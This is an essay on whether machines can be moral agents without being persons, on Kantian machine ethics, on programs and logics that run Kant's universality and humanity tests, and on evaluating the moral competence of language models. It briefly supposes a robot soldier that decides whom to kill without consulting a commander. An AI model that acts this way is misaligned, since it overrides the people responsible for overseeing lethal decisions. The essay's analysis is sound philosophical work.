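Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, suggest that a machine could be a moral agent without being a person. They propose that people can wrong a being only if it can consciously register that something has helped or frustrated its interests. People could therefore wrong a "philosophical Vulcan", an imaginary being that is conscious but has no pleasant or unpleasant experiences, because it could notice that someone had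 thwarted its plans. A machine without consciousness could not notice this, but it might still be able to deliberate about what is right.

They illustrate such deliberation with a toaster that turns on a warning light because it has concluded that it ought to warn people of the heat. This toaster can do too little to count as a moral agent, but a system that could identify what matters morally, weigh competing principles and decide well in many unfamiliar cases might count as one in a limited sense. In *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, Torrance gives the example of a robot soldier that decides whom to kill without asking a commander. Such a robot might have responsibilities towards people even though nobody had any duty of care towards it.

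Formosa and colleagues present this only as a possibility, and it fails if moral deliberation requires consciousness. Semler denies that it does. Formosa and colleagues also admit that their account of patiency has trouble with ecosystems, which some people think can be wronged. They deny that existing AI systems have even the agency of a bacterium, which adjusts its course to survive, partly because they think language models cannot adapt to new contexts. That is doubtful for models that revise their plans as they work.

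If developers built such agents, people would have to decide what to let them do. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) imagines machines that have no feelings yet act from morality, not merely in accordance with it. One could argue that nobody should mind whether a human being or one of these machines makes a given decision. Nobody has a reason to prefer one of two equally competent human doctors to the other, and preferring the human to the machine could look like prejudice in favour of our own species.

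Semler rejects this conclusion because the machine differs from a human agent in two ways. Others can wrong a human agent but not the machine. A human agent also feels emotions, while the machine has at most states that play the same role. She argues that these differences matter when a decision involves relationships or certain forms of responsibility, and that they give people grounds for reserving some decisions for humans, though she does not claim that humans decide better.

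Whether to stop a dying man's treatment is plausibly a decision of this kind, because his children love him and will have to live with the result. Criminal sentencing is plausibly another. A judge who has jailed an innocent person can feel remorse and lose her post or reputation, whereas an artificial judge could correct its error without remorse or loss. But Semler's argument gives little reason to keep a machine from deciding to refuse to make a false promise to a supplier, since that decision calls for no close relationship and leaves nobody with anything to regret.

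### The case for keeping agency and patiency together

Torrance, in *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, sets out what he calls the Organic view, which links moral agency to sentience:

1. A moral agent needs *empathic rationality*, which includes the ability to identify with what others experience.
2. Only a sentient being has this ability.
3. Others can wrong any sentient being.
4. Every moral agent is therefore a being that others can wrong.

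For example, a machine could work out that a late payment would ruin the valve supplier's owner, and count this against paying late. A person who has been afraid of losing a home also has some idea of what ruin would be like for the owner. On the Organic view, moral decisions depend on this kind of understanding. Torrance concedes that the view may be wrong but thinks machine ethicists should take it seriously.

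Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, objects to requiring sentience for moral agency because nobody can observe whether another being has feelings. People's guesses are also unreliable. They readily attribute suffering to mammals but often doubt that fish suffer, though fish use tools and cooperate. This makes the requirement hard to apply but does not show that it is false, since moral agency could depend on feelings that nobody can observe.

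Tollon's more direct reply is that a being need not be a moral patient to be a moral agent. He thinks a machine could be responsible for what it did whether or not anyone could punish it. This answers another argument that moral agents must be moral patients, that blame would be pointless if nothing could be done to the culprit. Someone who confesses to a fraud an hour before dying is still responsible for it, although it is too late for punishment. The example only partly supports Tollon, because this person could have been punished earlier and the machine never could.

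Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, challenges the separation between moral agency and personhood. He argues that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems could be appropriate objects of attitudes such as love, and therefore of moral concern, even if they were not conscious. If he is right, it might be possible to wrong a machine that is not conscious.

Kant links moral agency to moral standing through autonomy, not sentience, so a machine that really gave itself the moral law would be an end in itself. A Kantian can therefore accept that a machine is a moral agent without being a person only if it is a lesser kind of agent, one that responds to moral considerations without binding itself by the moral law. Such a machine might be a limited moral agent in Formosa and colleagues' sense. But a Kantian would not hold it responsible for its actions, so the firm could not pass any blame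 on to it.

### Tonkens's dilemma

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens asked whether Kant's ethics would permit anyone to build a Kantian moral agent. White quotes his argument in *Autonomous Reboot*. Tonkens takes the goal of machine ethics to be a robot that always acts ethically. He argues that if its rules predetermine everything it does, it has no free will and so is not a Kantian moral agent, however well it behaves. His example is a military robot that could not disobey a sound order to shoot. If its makers give it free will, they create an end in itself to serve human purposes. Tonkens concludes that they treat it merely as a means, so a Kantian cannot build a Kantian moral agent without violating Kant's ethics.

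Tonkens adds that the makers would be hypocrites for expecting the machine to follow principles that forbade its creation. In the worst case, the machine would reason correctly from those principles and find its own existence abhorrent. The makers would also owe it rights and a status like a human being's, which he assumes they do not want to grant.

The argument about freedom needs to distinguish rules that produce a decision from safeguards that would intervene only if the decision went the other way. Benossi and Bernecker discuss a case by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which Black wants Jones to kill Smith and has set up a device that will control Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to kill Smith on his own, so the device does nothing. Many philosophers hold Jones responsible, although he could not have avoided the killing. Similarly, a model may have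 had its own reason for refusing to make the false promise, even if a filter would have blocked the promise anyway. Tonkens's argument applies to a machine whose makers' rules produce its decisions, as with the military robot.

White agrees with Tonkens that a real Kantian agent must sometimes be able to act immorally. But in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant declines to define freedom as the ability to choose for or against the moral law, and what he calls a holy will never chooses against it. So if a machine always acted morally, that would not prove it was unfree.

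The argument about means moves too quickly from creating a being for a purpose to treating it *merely* as a means. A couple may want a child partly so that someone will take over the farm, and they do no wrong if they also raise the child for its own sake and let it choose another career. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that parents bring a person into the world without that person's consent, and so owe it to the child to make it content with its condition as far as they can. He adds that they may not destroy the child as if it were something they had manufactured. He does not conclude that having children is wrong.

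*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* similarly concludes that the makers of machines that resemble human beings in every morally relevant respect would probably owe those machines more than people owe to human strangers, much as parents owe more to their own children. The philosopher Kurt Baier raised a version of Tonkens's objection against the belief that God made human beings for a purpose. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2024) expresses doubt that the objection succeeds against that belief but applies it to people who would create artificial persons.

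Tonkens's objection is stronger against selling such machines than against creating them. Few firms would buy a purchasing agent with free will, because they would have to let it stop buying valves and could not delete it when a cheaper model came out.

### Two replies from White

White answers Tonkens first with Kant's account of conscience. Kant writes that people who have followed their conscience have done all that anyone can demand of them. White argues that if engineers created a moral agent in good conscience and left it free to follow its own, they would not violate the categorical imperative, and the machine would have no reason to be disgusted by its existence. The machine's freedom matters more to this argument than the engineers' sincerity, because sincerity may lessen their blame but does not by itself protect the machine from being used, as leaving it free to live by its own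 conscience does.

White takes his other reply from Laszlo Versenyi, who argued in 1974 that it does not matter whether a moral agent has a human body or a mechanical one. The moral law requires people to promote moral ends, not specifically human ones. People who could build moral robots but did not would be neglecting one of their natural gifts, and nobody can will such neglect as a universal law. On this argument, Kantians must build Kantian machines if they can.

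The requirement is doubtful because Kant's duty to develop one's talents lets people choose which talents to develop. A gifted engineer may build bridges instead of robots, so Versenyi's argument supports at most a permission to build such a robot. He also concedes that nobody could make the robot perfectly safe, because it would need almost infinite knowledge of what helps and harms people. He suggests giving it the same moral structure as human beings, which would presumably make it as fallible as they are. Anyone who makes this reply therefore gives up the perfectly reliable robot that Tonkens took to be the goal.

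### Keeping machines from becoming persons

Benossi and Bernecker argue that it is permissible for developers to avoid these duties by making sure that their machines never become persons. They note that the closer robots come to being persons, the less acceptable it is to use them for dull, dirty and dangerous work. But they see a possible objection, that Kant's ethics would not allow anyone to stop a child from developing into a moral agent.

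Benossi and Bernecker use generous interpretations of Kant to examine whether a robot could have a similar claim. Allen Wood extends respect to beings that have only part of a rational nature, such as animals that have preferences and act on them. Korsgaard holds that animals are ends in themselves in one sense, because things can be good or bad for them. Benossi and Bernecker reply that nothing is good or bad for a robot, and that any behaviour resembling pain or desire would result from its programming. They add that people can will a world in which everyone prevents robots from becoming moral persons, but not one in which people do this to one another, because that would destroy humanity's ability to act morally.

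The point about programming is weak, because breeders gave retrievers their eagerness to fetch and the eagerness still belongs to the dogs. The argument is better if it relies only on the claim that nothing is good or bad for a robot, but it is then more convincing in some cases than in others. If developers decide not to build a machine that could become a person, there is nobody for them to wrong. If they design a simple machine that will stay simple, the claim is very plausible. But if they hold back a machine that has already begun to develop aims and preferences, the case looks more like that of the child, and they would need evidence that nothing was yet good or bad for the machine.

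Benossi and Bernecker think there are limits on how people may use robots, even if robots have no claims. They argue that letting an autonomous robot kill enemy soldiers disregards the dignity of the people killed, even if it spares soldiers on the robot's side from trauma. They also oppose building robots that would reduce human beings to something like slavery. These limits come from duties to human beings, so they apply to any machine, however simple.

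### If the principle only has to govern conduct

Tonkens's dilemma is a problem for someone who wants a machine to adopt the moral law as its own reason. A manufacturer that only wants its purchasing agent to follow a ban on deceit can accept that the agent is not free. An agent that could not send a false promise would not be a Kantian moral agent, but it would be better purchasing software. The manufacturer would not be treating a person merely as a means, because the agent would not be a person. Sanwoolu's proposal avoids the dilemma in the same way.

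White fears that if machine ethicists care only whether a machine's acts match the right acts, people will start to think of their own morality as rule-following too, with no role for conscience or good will. Anthony Beavers calls this outcome "ethical nihilism". It is a risk, but people can judge software by its conduct and still ask more of one another, just as a school can use calculators and still expect pupils to understand arithmetic. Torrance proposes keeping the standards for machines and people apart with a "paraethics", a set of quasi-moral expectations for machines that are not moral agents in the strict sense. It would include separate guidelines for fields such as policing and medical care.

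The manufacturer still needs good grounds for believing that its agent is not a person or a moral patient. Some AI companies already have model welfare policies because they are unsure of their models' moral status. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* recommends that designers avoid building AI systems whose moral status is unclear, and that they design systems to prompt reactions that match their real status. A purchasing agent with no feelings, for example, should not tell the manager that his request hurt it. Keeping the agent's status clear is harder, because recognising a cleverly disguised false promise takes much of the flexible judgement that leads people to wonder whether an AI system is a moral agent.

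## Programs that run Kant's tests

If something as simple as a pocket calculator could carry out Kant's test, a system would not have to be a subject to apply the categorical imperative, at least in one sense of "apply". Nobody wonders about a calculator's moral status, whereas a purchasing agent that runs on a language model is flexible enough to make people wonder about its own. Several researchers have tried to write a program that carries out the test, or a logic that such a program could use.

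### The worry that the test is empty

Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, describes the simplest design, in which the machine checks a maxim for consistency and classifies the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Powers warns that this check may be vacuous, because it would rule out only maxims that obviously contradict themselves, such as "I will pay the supplier on Friday and not pay the supplier on Friday." To find a contradiction in "I will promise a payment that I know will never come," the machine also needs the information that promises work only if people believe them.

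*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) compares three accounts of how the categorical imperative works. In the first, the machine simply deduces actions from facts. The second uses commonsense reasoning, which allows for exceptions. The third resembles the way people revise their beliefs when a new one conflicts with the old ones. Powers also suggests adding further maxims and "buttressing" rules.

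Ordinary logic handles exceptions badly because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (McDonald, 2022) recounts an example from Powers. Kant's argument that suicide out of self-love is wrong relies on the claim that the purpose of self-love is to further life. That claim holds in general, but even Kant might allow someone to die to save the people they love. A program would need a *non-monotonic* logic, in which learning about the exception can cancel the conclusion.

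### A hundred lines in a theorem prover

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, added the formula of universal law to Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs and can search for them. Singh wrote about 100 lines of code on top of an existing library for dyadic deontic logic, a logic of obligation in which O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B.

Singh writes a maxim as (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G." Someone *wills* the maxim if they do A in every possible world where C holds. The maxim is *effective* if they reach G when they will the maxim and not otherwise. Singh's new axiom prohibits any maxim that would be ineffective if everyone willed it.

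This follows Korsgaard's reading of Kant, in which what people can will depends on what they can will without contradiction, not on their tastes. On her *practical contradiction* reading, a maxim fails if universal adoption would defeat its own purpose. On the older logical reading, it fails only if universal adoption would make the act impossible, which works for promises but not for violence. In Singh's example, a mother kills her crying children to get some sleep. Her maxim passes the logical test, because killing would still be possible if every mother did this. It fails Korsgaard's test because a woman who wants to sleep also wants to be alive, and in that world her own mother might have killed her as a baby.

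Singh gives the prover two facts about lying. A lie achieves its goal only if somebody believes it, and nobody would believe it if everyone told the same falsehood. From these facts, the prover derives that lying is prohibited. A joke can also be a false statement, but it can achieve its goal without being believed, and the prover classifies joking as permissible.

Singh tested the system with eight statements that a faithful version of Kant's ethics should satisfy. For example, obligations should never contradict each other, an obligation for one person should hold for everyone, and the system should be able to prohibit both breaking conventions and committing violence. Singh's version passed all eight. A version based on the philosopher Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation passed two, and the original logic without any Kantian axiom passed none. Singh chose the tests and used them while building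 the system, so the score measures agreement with one interpretation of Kant, not how well the system would judge new cases.

Singh's prover reaches Korsgaard's verdict on lying to a murderer without using her reasoning. In a famous objection to Kant, a murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. Korsgaard replies that the murderer must be hiding his intentions, so lying to him is lying to a liar, which can pass the test. Singh gives the prover three assumptions from this argument, but according to a comment in the code, its proof that the lie is permissible does not use the commonsense assumptions.

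One of the definitions also has a problem. Singh found that the axiom becomes inconsistent if it covers maxims like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", and so restricted it to *well-formed* maxims. Singh defines a maxim as well-formed for someone if, in every world, "if C, then A" is false and "if C, then G" is false. In ordinary propositional logic, "if C, then A" is false only when C holds and A does not. Taken literally, the definition means that the person never performs the act, and so never wills the maxim. Any statement about what would follow if everyone willed the maxim is then automatically true, because not everyone does. The axiom would therefore prohibit every well-formed maxim, including the joke.

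The error is easy to fix by requiring only that C *can* hold without A or G. But it shows that a person still has to check that the definitions mean what their author intended, because a theorem prover only ensures that a conclusion follows from them.

### The false promise as a proof

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) builds a logic around willing and causing, using written proofs instead of software. In the main example, Karli wants money to travel and falsely promises her friend Jan that she will repay it. The proof also works for the purchasing agent, here called *p*, and the valve supplier, *s*.

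| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Does(*p*, *b*) | *p* performs action *b* |
| Wills(*p*, φ) | *p* wills that φ be true |
| Causes(φ, ψ) | φ brings about ψ |
| For(φ, ψ) | the maxim of doing φ in order to achieve ψ |
| ∀*x*, ∃*x* | for every *x*; for at least one *x* |
| φ → ψ | if φ, then ψ |
| ¬φ | not φ |

The maxim of sending the false promise to get the valves is:

M = For(Does(*p*, falsePromise(*s*)), HasValves(*p*))

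Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims because people could tailor the circumstances to get the verdict they want. This removes the condition that the firm is short of cash.

To form the universal law, Olson replaces names with variables. The agent, and anything else named in the purpose, becomes "everyone" or "everything". A name that occurs only in the action becomes "someone". The law is that everyone who wants valves makes a false promise to someone:

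U = ∀*x* (Wills(*x*, HasValves(*x*)) → ∃*y* Does(*x*, falsePromise(*y*)))

The proof needs three facts about the world:

- *Other buyers*: at least one other buyer wants valves.
- *Belief*: a promise of payment gets a buyer valves only if the supplier believes it.
- *Fragile trust*: suppliers believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

It also uses three rules about willing. Anyone who wills something also wills whatever follows from it. Nobody wills both a thing and its opposite. If someone acts for a purpose, the act is a cause of that purpose.

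The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that *p* wills the universal law U.
2. Another buyer wants valves, so under U that buyer makes a false promise. *p* therefore wills a world with a false promise in it.
3. By *fragile trust*, no supplier in that world believes promises of payment, and *p* wills this too.
4. By *belief*, promises in that world do not get anyone valves. A false promise is a kind of promise, so *p* wills ¬Causes(Does(*p*, falsePromise(*s*)), HasValves(*p*)).
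5. Suppose that *p* also wills its own maxim M. Acting for a purpose implies that the act causes it, so *p* wills Causes(Does(*p*, falsePromise(*s*)), HasValves(*p*)).
6. *p* now wills a statement and its opposite, which the logic rules out. The maxim is impermissible.

None of the three facts is a moral claim, and nobody has to enter a rule against lying. This is a good answer to Powers's worry about emptiness, since the verdict comes from a formal test and some ordinary knowledge about trade. Because the test covers purposes, it can also distinguish acts that look alike. In Olson's example, one person cuts a rival with a knife to get a job, and a surgeon cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life. The surgeon's maxim would still work if every surgeon acted on it.

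### How much the facts decide

The proof reaches the right verdict, but *fragile trust* is too strong because it implies that one false promise anywhere destroys all trust in promises. The agent's own maxim includes a false promise, so by steps 3 and 4 the agent cannot get the valves by making that promise, even if every other buyer is honest. The contradiction therefore follows from M alone, without the universal law.

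This misses Kant's point. The liar in his example succeeds because other people are honest, and the maxim fails only when everyone adopts it. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional lies, and plans to add expressions such as "most" and "few". A better fact would be that suppliers stop believing promises if *most* buyers lie. Singh avoids the problem by assuming that nobody believes a falsehood that everyone tells.

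Adding a true fact can also make the test forbid an honest action. Suppose the purchasing agent pays by bank transfer in order to get the valves. The universal law is that everyone who wants valves makes a bank transfer to someone. An engineer then adds the true fact that one other buyer wants valves and pays only by card, which contradicts the law. By the rule that whoever wills something wills what follows from it, the agent wills both that this buyer makes a transfer and that the buyer does not, so the agent's own payment becomes impermissible.

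To prevent this, someone has to decide which facts carry over into the imagined world. Facts about how trust works should carry over, but not facts about how people happen to pay. The original proof also needs the particular fact that another buyer wants valves, so the rule cannot be to keep general laws and drop all particular facts. Powers was right to expect non-monotonic reasoning here, since a new fact can cancel a permission.

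Permissions are also harder to establish than prohibitions. In Olson's logic, a maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows from willing it together with its universal law. The logic includes all the rules of first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every set of first-order statements, whether the set implies a contradiction. A program that searches systematically will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but may search forever if there is none.

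A program could therefore confirm that the false promise is impermissible but might never confirm that an honest order is permissible. Sometimes it can get around this by building a small model in which all the statements are true, which proves that they are consistent, but no method of this kind works in every case. Singh used a tool called Nitpick to check that the new axiom was consistent, and it found a model with one possible world and two people.

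Engineers would have to set a time limit and decide what the agent does if the search finds no contradiction by then. If the agent sends the message, it may be acting on a maxim that a longer search would have shown to be contradictory. If it holds the message back, it will block some honest orders. Olson's cautious default is to treat a maxim as impermissible unless the system can prove it permissible.

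### A duty to help, for a being that needs no help

Olson also formalises Kant's argument against never helping anyone. In this version, Karli refuses to help others in order to have time for leisure. The background facts are that every agent wants leisure and that no agent stays alive without help from another. Olson includes the second because people need someone to feed them as infants and need doctors when they are sick.

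If everyone who wanted leisure helped nobody, nobody would help Karli, and she would not be alive. But she must be alive to will anything, so when she wills her maxim she also wills that she is alive. Olson calls this conflict a *contradiction in the will*. It produces an imperfect duty to help some people at some times. The false promise produces a *contradiction in conception*, which creates a perfect duty never to make a false promise for that purpose.

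Suppose the maxim belongs to an AI system that can keep itself running without anyone's help. The fact about needing help must then cover only human beings, so nothing follows about whether the AI survives. The logic still produces a contradiction, but oddly it comes from the human beings. If every agent wants leisure, every human being does, and wanting something requires being alive. The imagined world therefore contains living people who need help to survive but get none.

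An engineer could correct this by limiting the fact about leisure to agents that are alive. The contradiction then disappears and the AI's maxim passes, because the AI can consistently will a world in which every human has died for lack of help and the AI has plenty of free time.

One could reply that existing AI systems do need people, who supply electricity and replace broken servers. Olson's proof would work for these systems if "running" replaced "alive". But the duty would last only as long as the systems needed people. Kant's own argument has a similar limit, because it starts from a rational being that has needs.

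This is a reason to test the developer's maxim instead of the machine's. A developer who decides to save money by building systems that never help anyone is still a human being who sometimes needs help, so the developer's maxim fails even if the machine's would pass.

Olson's corollary raises a different problem. Because never helping is impermissible, Olson concludes that Karli has a duty to help someone. But in the logic, a maxim is obligatory if doing the opposite *for the same purpose* is impermissible, so Karli's duty is to help someone in order to have time for leisure. By the same definition, the purchasing agent must refrain from the false promise in order to get the valves. Kant's merchant, who is honest because honesty is profitable, would satisfy a duty of this kind, though Olson wants machines to do the right thing for the right reasons.

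Under this definition, the same maxim can even be both obligatory and impermissible. Because helping takes time, an engineer might add the fact that helping people does not cause Karli to have leisure. Acting for a purpose implies that the act causes it, so the maxim of helping people for the sake of leisure would then contradict a known fact. To avoid this conflict, the logic would need to replace the purpose as well as the action, so that Karli's duty would be to help people for their own sake.

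### People as entries in a data file

Lindner and Bentzen (2018) turned the formula of humanity into working software in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*. They aimed to contribute to machine ethics, not to settle what Kant meant. In their program, the agent is a set of variables. A data file lists the agent's possible actions, their consequences, the people involved and what causes what. It also records who gains or loses from each event and which consequences are the goals of each action.

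Causation here is a matter of what would have happened otherwise. One event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The program then uses these definitions:

- An action treats someone as an *end* if at least one of its goals benefits them and none of its goals harms them.
- An action treats someone as a *means* if it affects them through something that causes one of its goals.
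- An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end.

For example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice's delight. The file contains one action, give_flowers, and two consequences, alice_happy and celia_happy. The flowers cause Alice's happiness, which causes Celia's. The only goal is celia_happy. Alice is a means, because her happiness affects her and brings about the goal, but not an end, because the goal does not benefit her. The program therefore classifies the gift as impermissible, even though everybody gains from it. If Bob's goals also include alice_happy, the gift becomes permissible.

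This makes the principle very demanding. Lindner and Bentzen note that people who take a taxi must have the driver's earnings among their goals. The principle can also rule out an honest purchase. Suppose the purchasing agent pays the supplier on time, the payment causes delivery, and the only goal in the file is to get the valves. The supplier is then a means and not an end, so the purchase is impermissible. An engineer can fix this by adding the supplier's payment to the list of goals. The agent would still order the same valves at the same price, so the new goal might not correspond to anything in how it works.

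A careless or dishonest engineer could also use the list to excuse a false promise. In Lindner and Bentzen's own version, Bob borrows $100 from Alice with the goal of keeping it forever. That goal harms her, so the program classifies the loan as impermissible. But suppose the manager's only goal is to get the valves, and the engineer lists non-payment as a consequence. If the engineer also lists the supplier's pleasure at receiving a large order as a goal, then one goal benefits the supplier, none harms him, and the program permits the false promise.

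The model leaves out why the promise is wrong. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) notes that the deceived person has not consented, but the data file has no standard entry for what the supplier believes or has agreed to.

The program needs another principle to represent duties that go beyond not using people. If Alice is drowning and Bob walks past, he is not using her as a means, so the program permits him to walk past. Lindner and Bentzen add a principle that the agent should choose, among permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people, which requires Bob to rescue Alice. They could not find a satisfactory way to represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents, because laziness and becoming an artist both benefit Bob.

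### Recognising persons

Kim, Hooker and Thomas Donaldson propose a hybrid system that gets facts from neural networks and judges them by principles written in modal logic. McDonald sets out the three principles. First, the agent must be able to rationally believe that it could carry out its plan if everyone had the same plan. Someone who steals a watch from an open display relies on other people not doing so, since the shop would otherwise increase its security. Second, the plan must do at least as much good as any alternative. Third, it must not conflict with other people's plans.

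McDonald thinks these principles can permit serious wrongs. In one of his examples, everyone owns a self-driving car and has agreed that, when a crash is unavoidable, a car may swerve towards pedestrians if there are fewer of them than passengers. The practice is possible for everyone, has everyone's agreement and saves more lives, but McDonald still considers it wrong because it treats the pedestrians merely as a means.

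McDonald concludes that machines need the formula of humanity but doubts that they could use it. Software might distinguish human beings from everything else perfectly and still lack the moral concept of a person, which philosophers define in conflicting ways. It is also hard to distinguish treating someone as a means from treating them as a *mere* means. McDonald thinks both judgments require ethical insight, which a neural network that only supplies facts does not provide.

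The car example supports the point about insight better than it supports McDonald's verdict. The passengers would be just as safe if the pedestrian jumped out of the way, so it is not obvious that the car uses the pedestrian as a means. In the classic trolley case, someone diverts a trolley from five people towards one. By the same reasoning, Lindner and Bentzen's definition does not count that one person as a means, because their death does not help to save the five. Lindner and Bentzen also offer a broader definition, under which anyone affected by a direct consequence of the action is a means. This makes diverting the trolley impermissible, because none of the goals benefits the person who dies. They leave the choice between the definitions to whoever builds the model.

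McDonald's objection has more force against a machine that has to work out for itself who is a person than against one that is given a list. Engineers could program the purchasing agent's software to treat every human being as a person, without resolving the disputes about animals. The engineers, rather than the software, would then supply the insight into who is a person. They would find it harder to list every way of merely using someone, since a new fraud may not resemble the old ones.

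### Who writes the maxim

A person prepares the input for each of these systems. Singh imagines a complete "ethics engine" in which an input parser would turn a real situation into a maxim, the Kantian test would evaluate the maxim, and an output parser would turn the verdict into an instruction. Singh built the test and describes turning real situations into maxims as an open problem.

The difficulty is deciding what to include in the maxim. In Singh's example, a military drone has to judge a plan to shorten a war by bombing a factory beside a hospital. A parser that left out the hospital would submit a different maxim. Olson acknowledges the same weakness. Killing a rival can also be described as "destroying a collection of cells", and under that description it might pass. Likewise, the false promise to the supplier can be described as sending an email, and everyone who wants valves can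 email suppliers without defeating anyone's purpose.

Too much detail is as bad as too little, as with the false promise made only to one kind of supplier on the first Tuesday in March. Olson's method removes some of this detail by replacing names with variables, but it does not change the description of the action. If an engineer defined an action called firstTuesdayInMarchPromise, the universal law would still be about promises made on that Tuesday.

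It is also not always obvious which details matter. Critics of Kant have argued that a man who marries a man acts on a maxim that fails Kant's test, since reproduction would stop if all men did so. According to Singh, Kantians often answer that the man's maxim is really to marry someone he loves, which passes. One has to know why people marry to see that this description is better.

Hooker and Kim require the most general description that still fits the agent's reasoning. One can find this description for a person by asking what they would do in other situations, but it is much less clear that software has any reasoning of its own.

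Language models could do some of this work. *DeonticBench* (2026) covers methods in which a language model translates ordinary text into a formal program and a separate solver runs it. Sanwoolu suggests that language models could form the maxims. The solver would still test whatever maxim it received, so if the translation were poor, the proof would be valid but about the wrong act.

### Classifying without adopting

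These programs "apply" Kant's principle in the weakest of the three senses. Given a maxim, some facts and a set of definitions, they can classify an act as falling under the principle. They do this more openly than most people can, because a prover can list the facts it used in a proof. This also makes mistakes in the definitions and facts visible.

The principle governs conduct only if someone connects the program's verdicts to actions. Lindner and Bentzen have robots in mind, and Singh writes that the prover is not ready for deployment. A manufacturer could in principle place such a program between the purchasing agent and its outgoing mail, and have it block any message whose maxim failed the test. The ban on false promises would then govern the whole system, if the maxims were accurate. The combined system would also be an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, and Sanwoolu classifies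 the machine that Powers had in mind the same way.

The programs do not adopt the principle as a reason. The formula Wills(*p*, U) represents willing, but a computer does not will anything just by processing it. The proof about the false promise would be the same if *p* stood for Karli, the purchasing agent or a river, so a machine without a will can run it, and the proof is not evidence that *p* has a will.

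The later reprint, *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), suggests that it is no criticism of a machine to say it achieves only an imitation of ethical deliberation, since many people may do no better. That is fair for the part of deliberation that these programs carry out, which is checking whether a given maxim leads to a contradiction. But people who deliberate also have to notice that a message is a promise and admit to themselves why they want to send it. Whoever enters the maxim has to do this for the program. If the manager describes the false promise as "an email to a supplier" and the program approves it, the manager is the one who has deceived the supplier.

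## Experiments on how language models apply moral principles

In 2024, Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini to both write and judge the maxim for Kant's test. Gemini's answer followed the form of the test but still went wrong.

### A verdict on an oven

Sanwoolu told Gemini that a man called Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked it to apply the categorical imperative as a Kantian would. Gemini attributed to Harry the maxim of using an inefficient oven to bake bread "even though it wastes energy and resources". It argued that if everyone used inefficient appliances, resources would soon run out, which would contradict the desire to have them in the future, and concluded that Harry had acted unethically.

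The question doesn't indicate that Harry knew the oven was inefficient, so the part about waste in Gemini's answer is invented. His purpose was presumably to have bread. If everybody baked in inefficient ovens, people would pay more for fuel but would still have bread, so this would not defeat his purpose. The answer's actual objection is that the results would be bad, which is a consequentialist criticism. The answer also includes a duty to respect the environment, but Kant would say the environment has only relative worth.

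Sanwoolu objects to the reasoning but not to the verdict. Sanwoolu argues that a Kantian could not will that everyone use whatever appliances they have, however inefficient, because each person will at some point need the resources this would use up. The argument resembles Kant's case against never helping anyone. But it depends on the factual premise that inefficient appliances would leave people without things they need. Anyone who grants that premise so easily could use the same test to forbid hot baths, since they also use up resources.

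When Sanwoolu asked what other maxims might lie behind the same act, Gemini supplied three more.

| Maxim attributed to Harry | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
| Use an inefficient oven although it wastes energy | Fails |
| Use whatever appliances are available, however inefficient | Probably fails |
| Use this oven because he cannot afford a better one | Could pass or fail, depending on the framing and context |
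| Use it this once, while working towards something more sustainable | More likely to pass |

Sanwoolu treats the maxim about cost as a sign that the model can simulate sensitivity to context. That seems fair, since poverty is a relevant fact. But the question contained no information about Harry's finances or plans, so anyone who wanted to acquit him could choose the last maxim. The phrase "this once" in that maxim also echoes Kant's description of wrongdoers. The model would have given a better answer by asking why Harry used the oven.

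This was a single conversation with a model that Google has since replaced, so it is weak evidence about current models. But it shows why testers cannot rely on whether an answer sounds Kantian.

### Performance and competence

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature* in February 2026. The paper distinguishes *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs for whatever reason, from *moral competence*, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. If the purchasing agent refuses to send the false promise, it performs well. It is competent only if it refuses because the promise is false, and not, for instance, because the manager's message contained the words "never pay".

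Language models are trained on so much of the internet that their training data already includes most standard moral test questions, along with commentary on the answers. A good answer might therefore come from moral reasoning or from imitating it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. According to UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed one of them, the philosopher Joshua May, they recommend adversarial questions, which are new to the model and designed so that it cannot succeed by guessing what people want to hear.

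*Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb's notes for a class at Stanford, gives a pair of cases that could be used to test what a model's moral judgments depend on. A couple want a child, but the husband is infertile and his father offers to help. In one case, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. In both cases, the child would be the husband's half-sibling. A model that reacted only to this resemblance to incest would condemn both arrangements, while one that responded to deceit and consent would distinguish between them.

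Haas and colleagues also want testers to repeat each question in different wordings and formats. They cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they chose from a list or answered briefly in their own words. Finally, they want testers to vary the facts, both some that matter morally and some that don't. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Engineers who write Kantian programs have to exclude irrelevant details, such as the date, from the maxim by hand, and this kind of test would show whether a model can do so unaided.

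May and his co-authors suggest developing separate evaluations for different cultures, and they do not think a clever test can solve the problem of moral disagreement between cultures. May himself believes that current AI systems lack moral competence but that future ones might have it.

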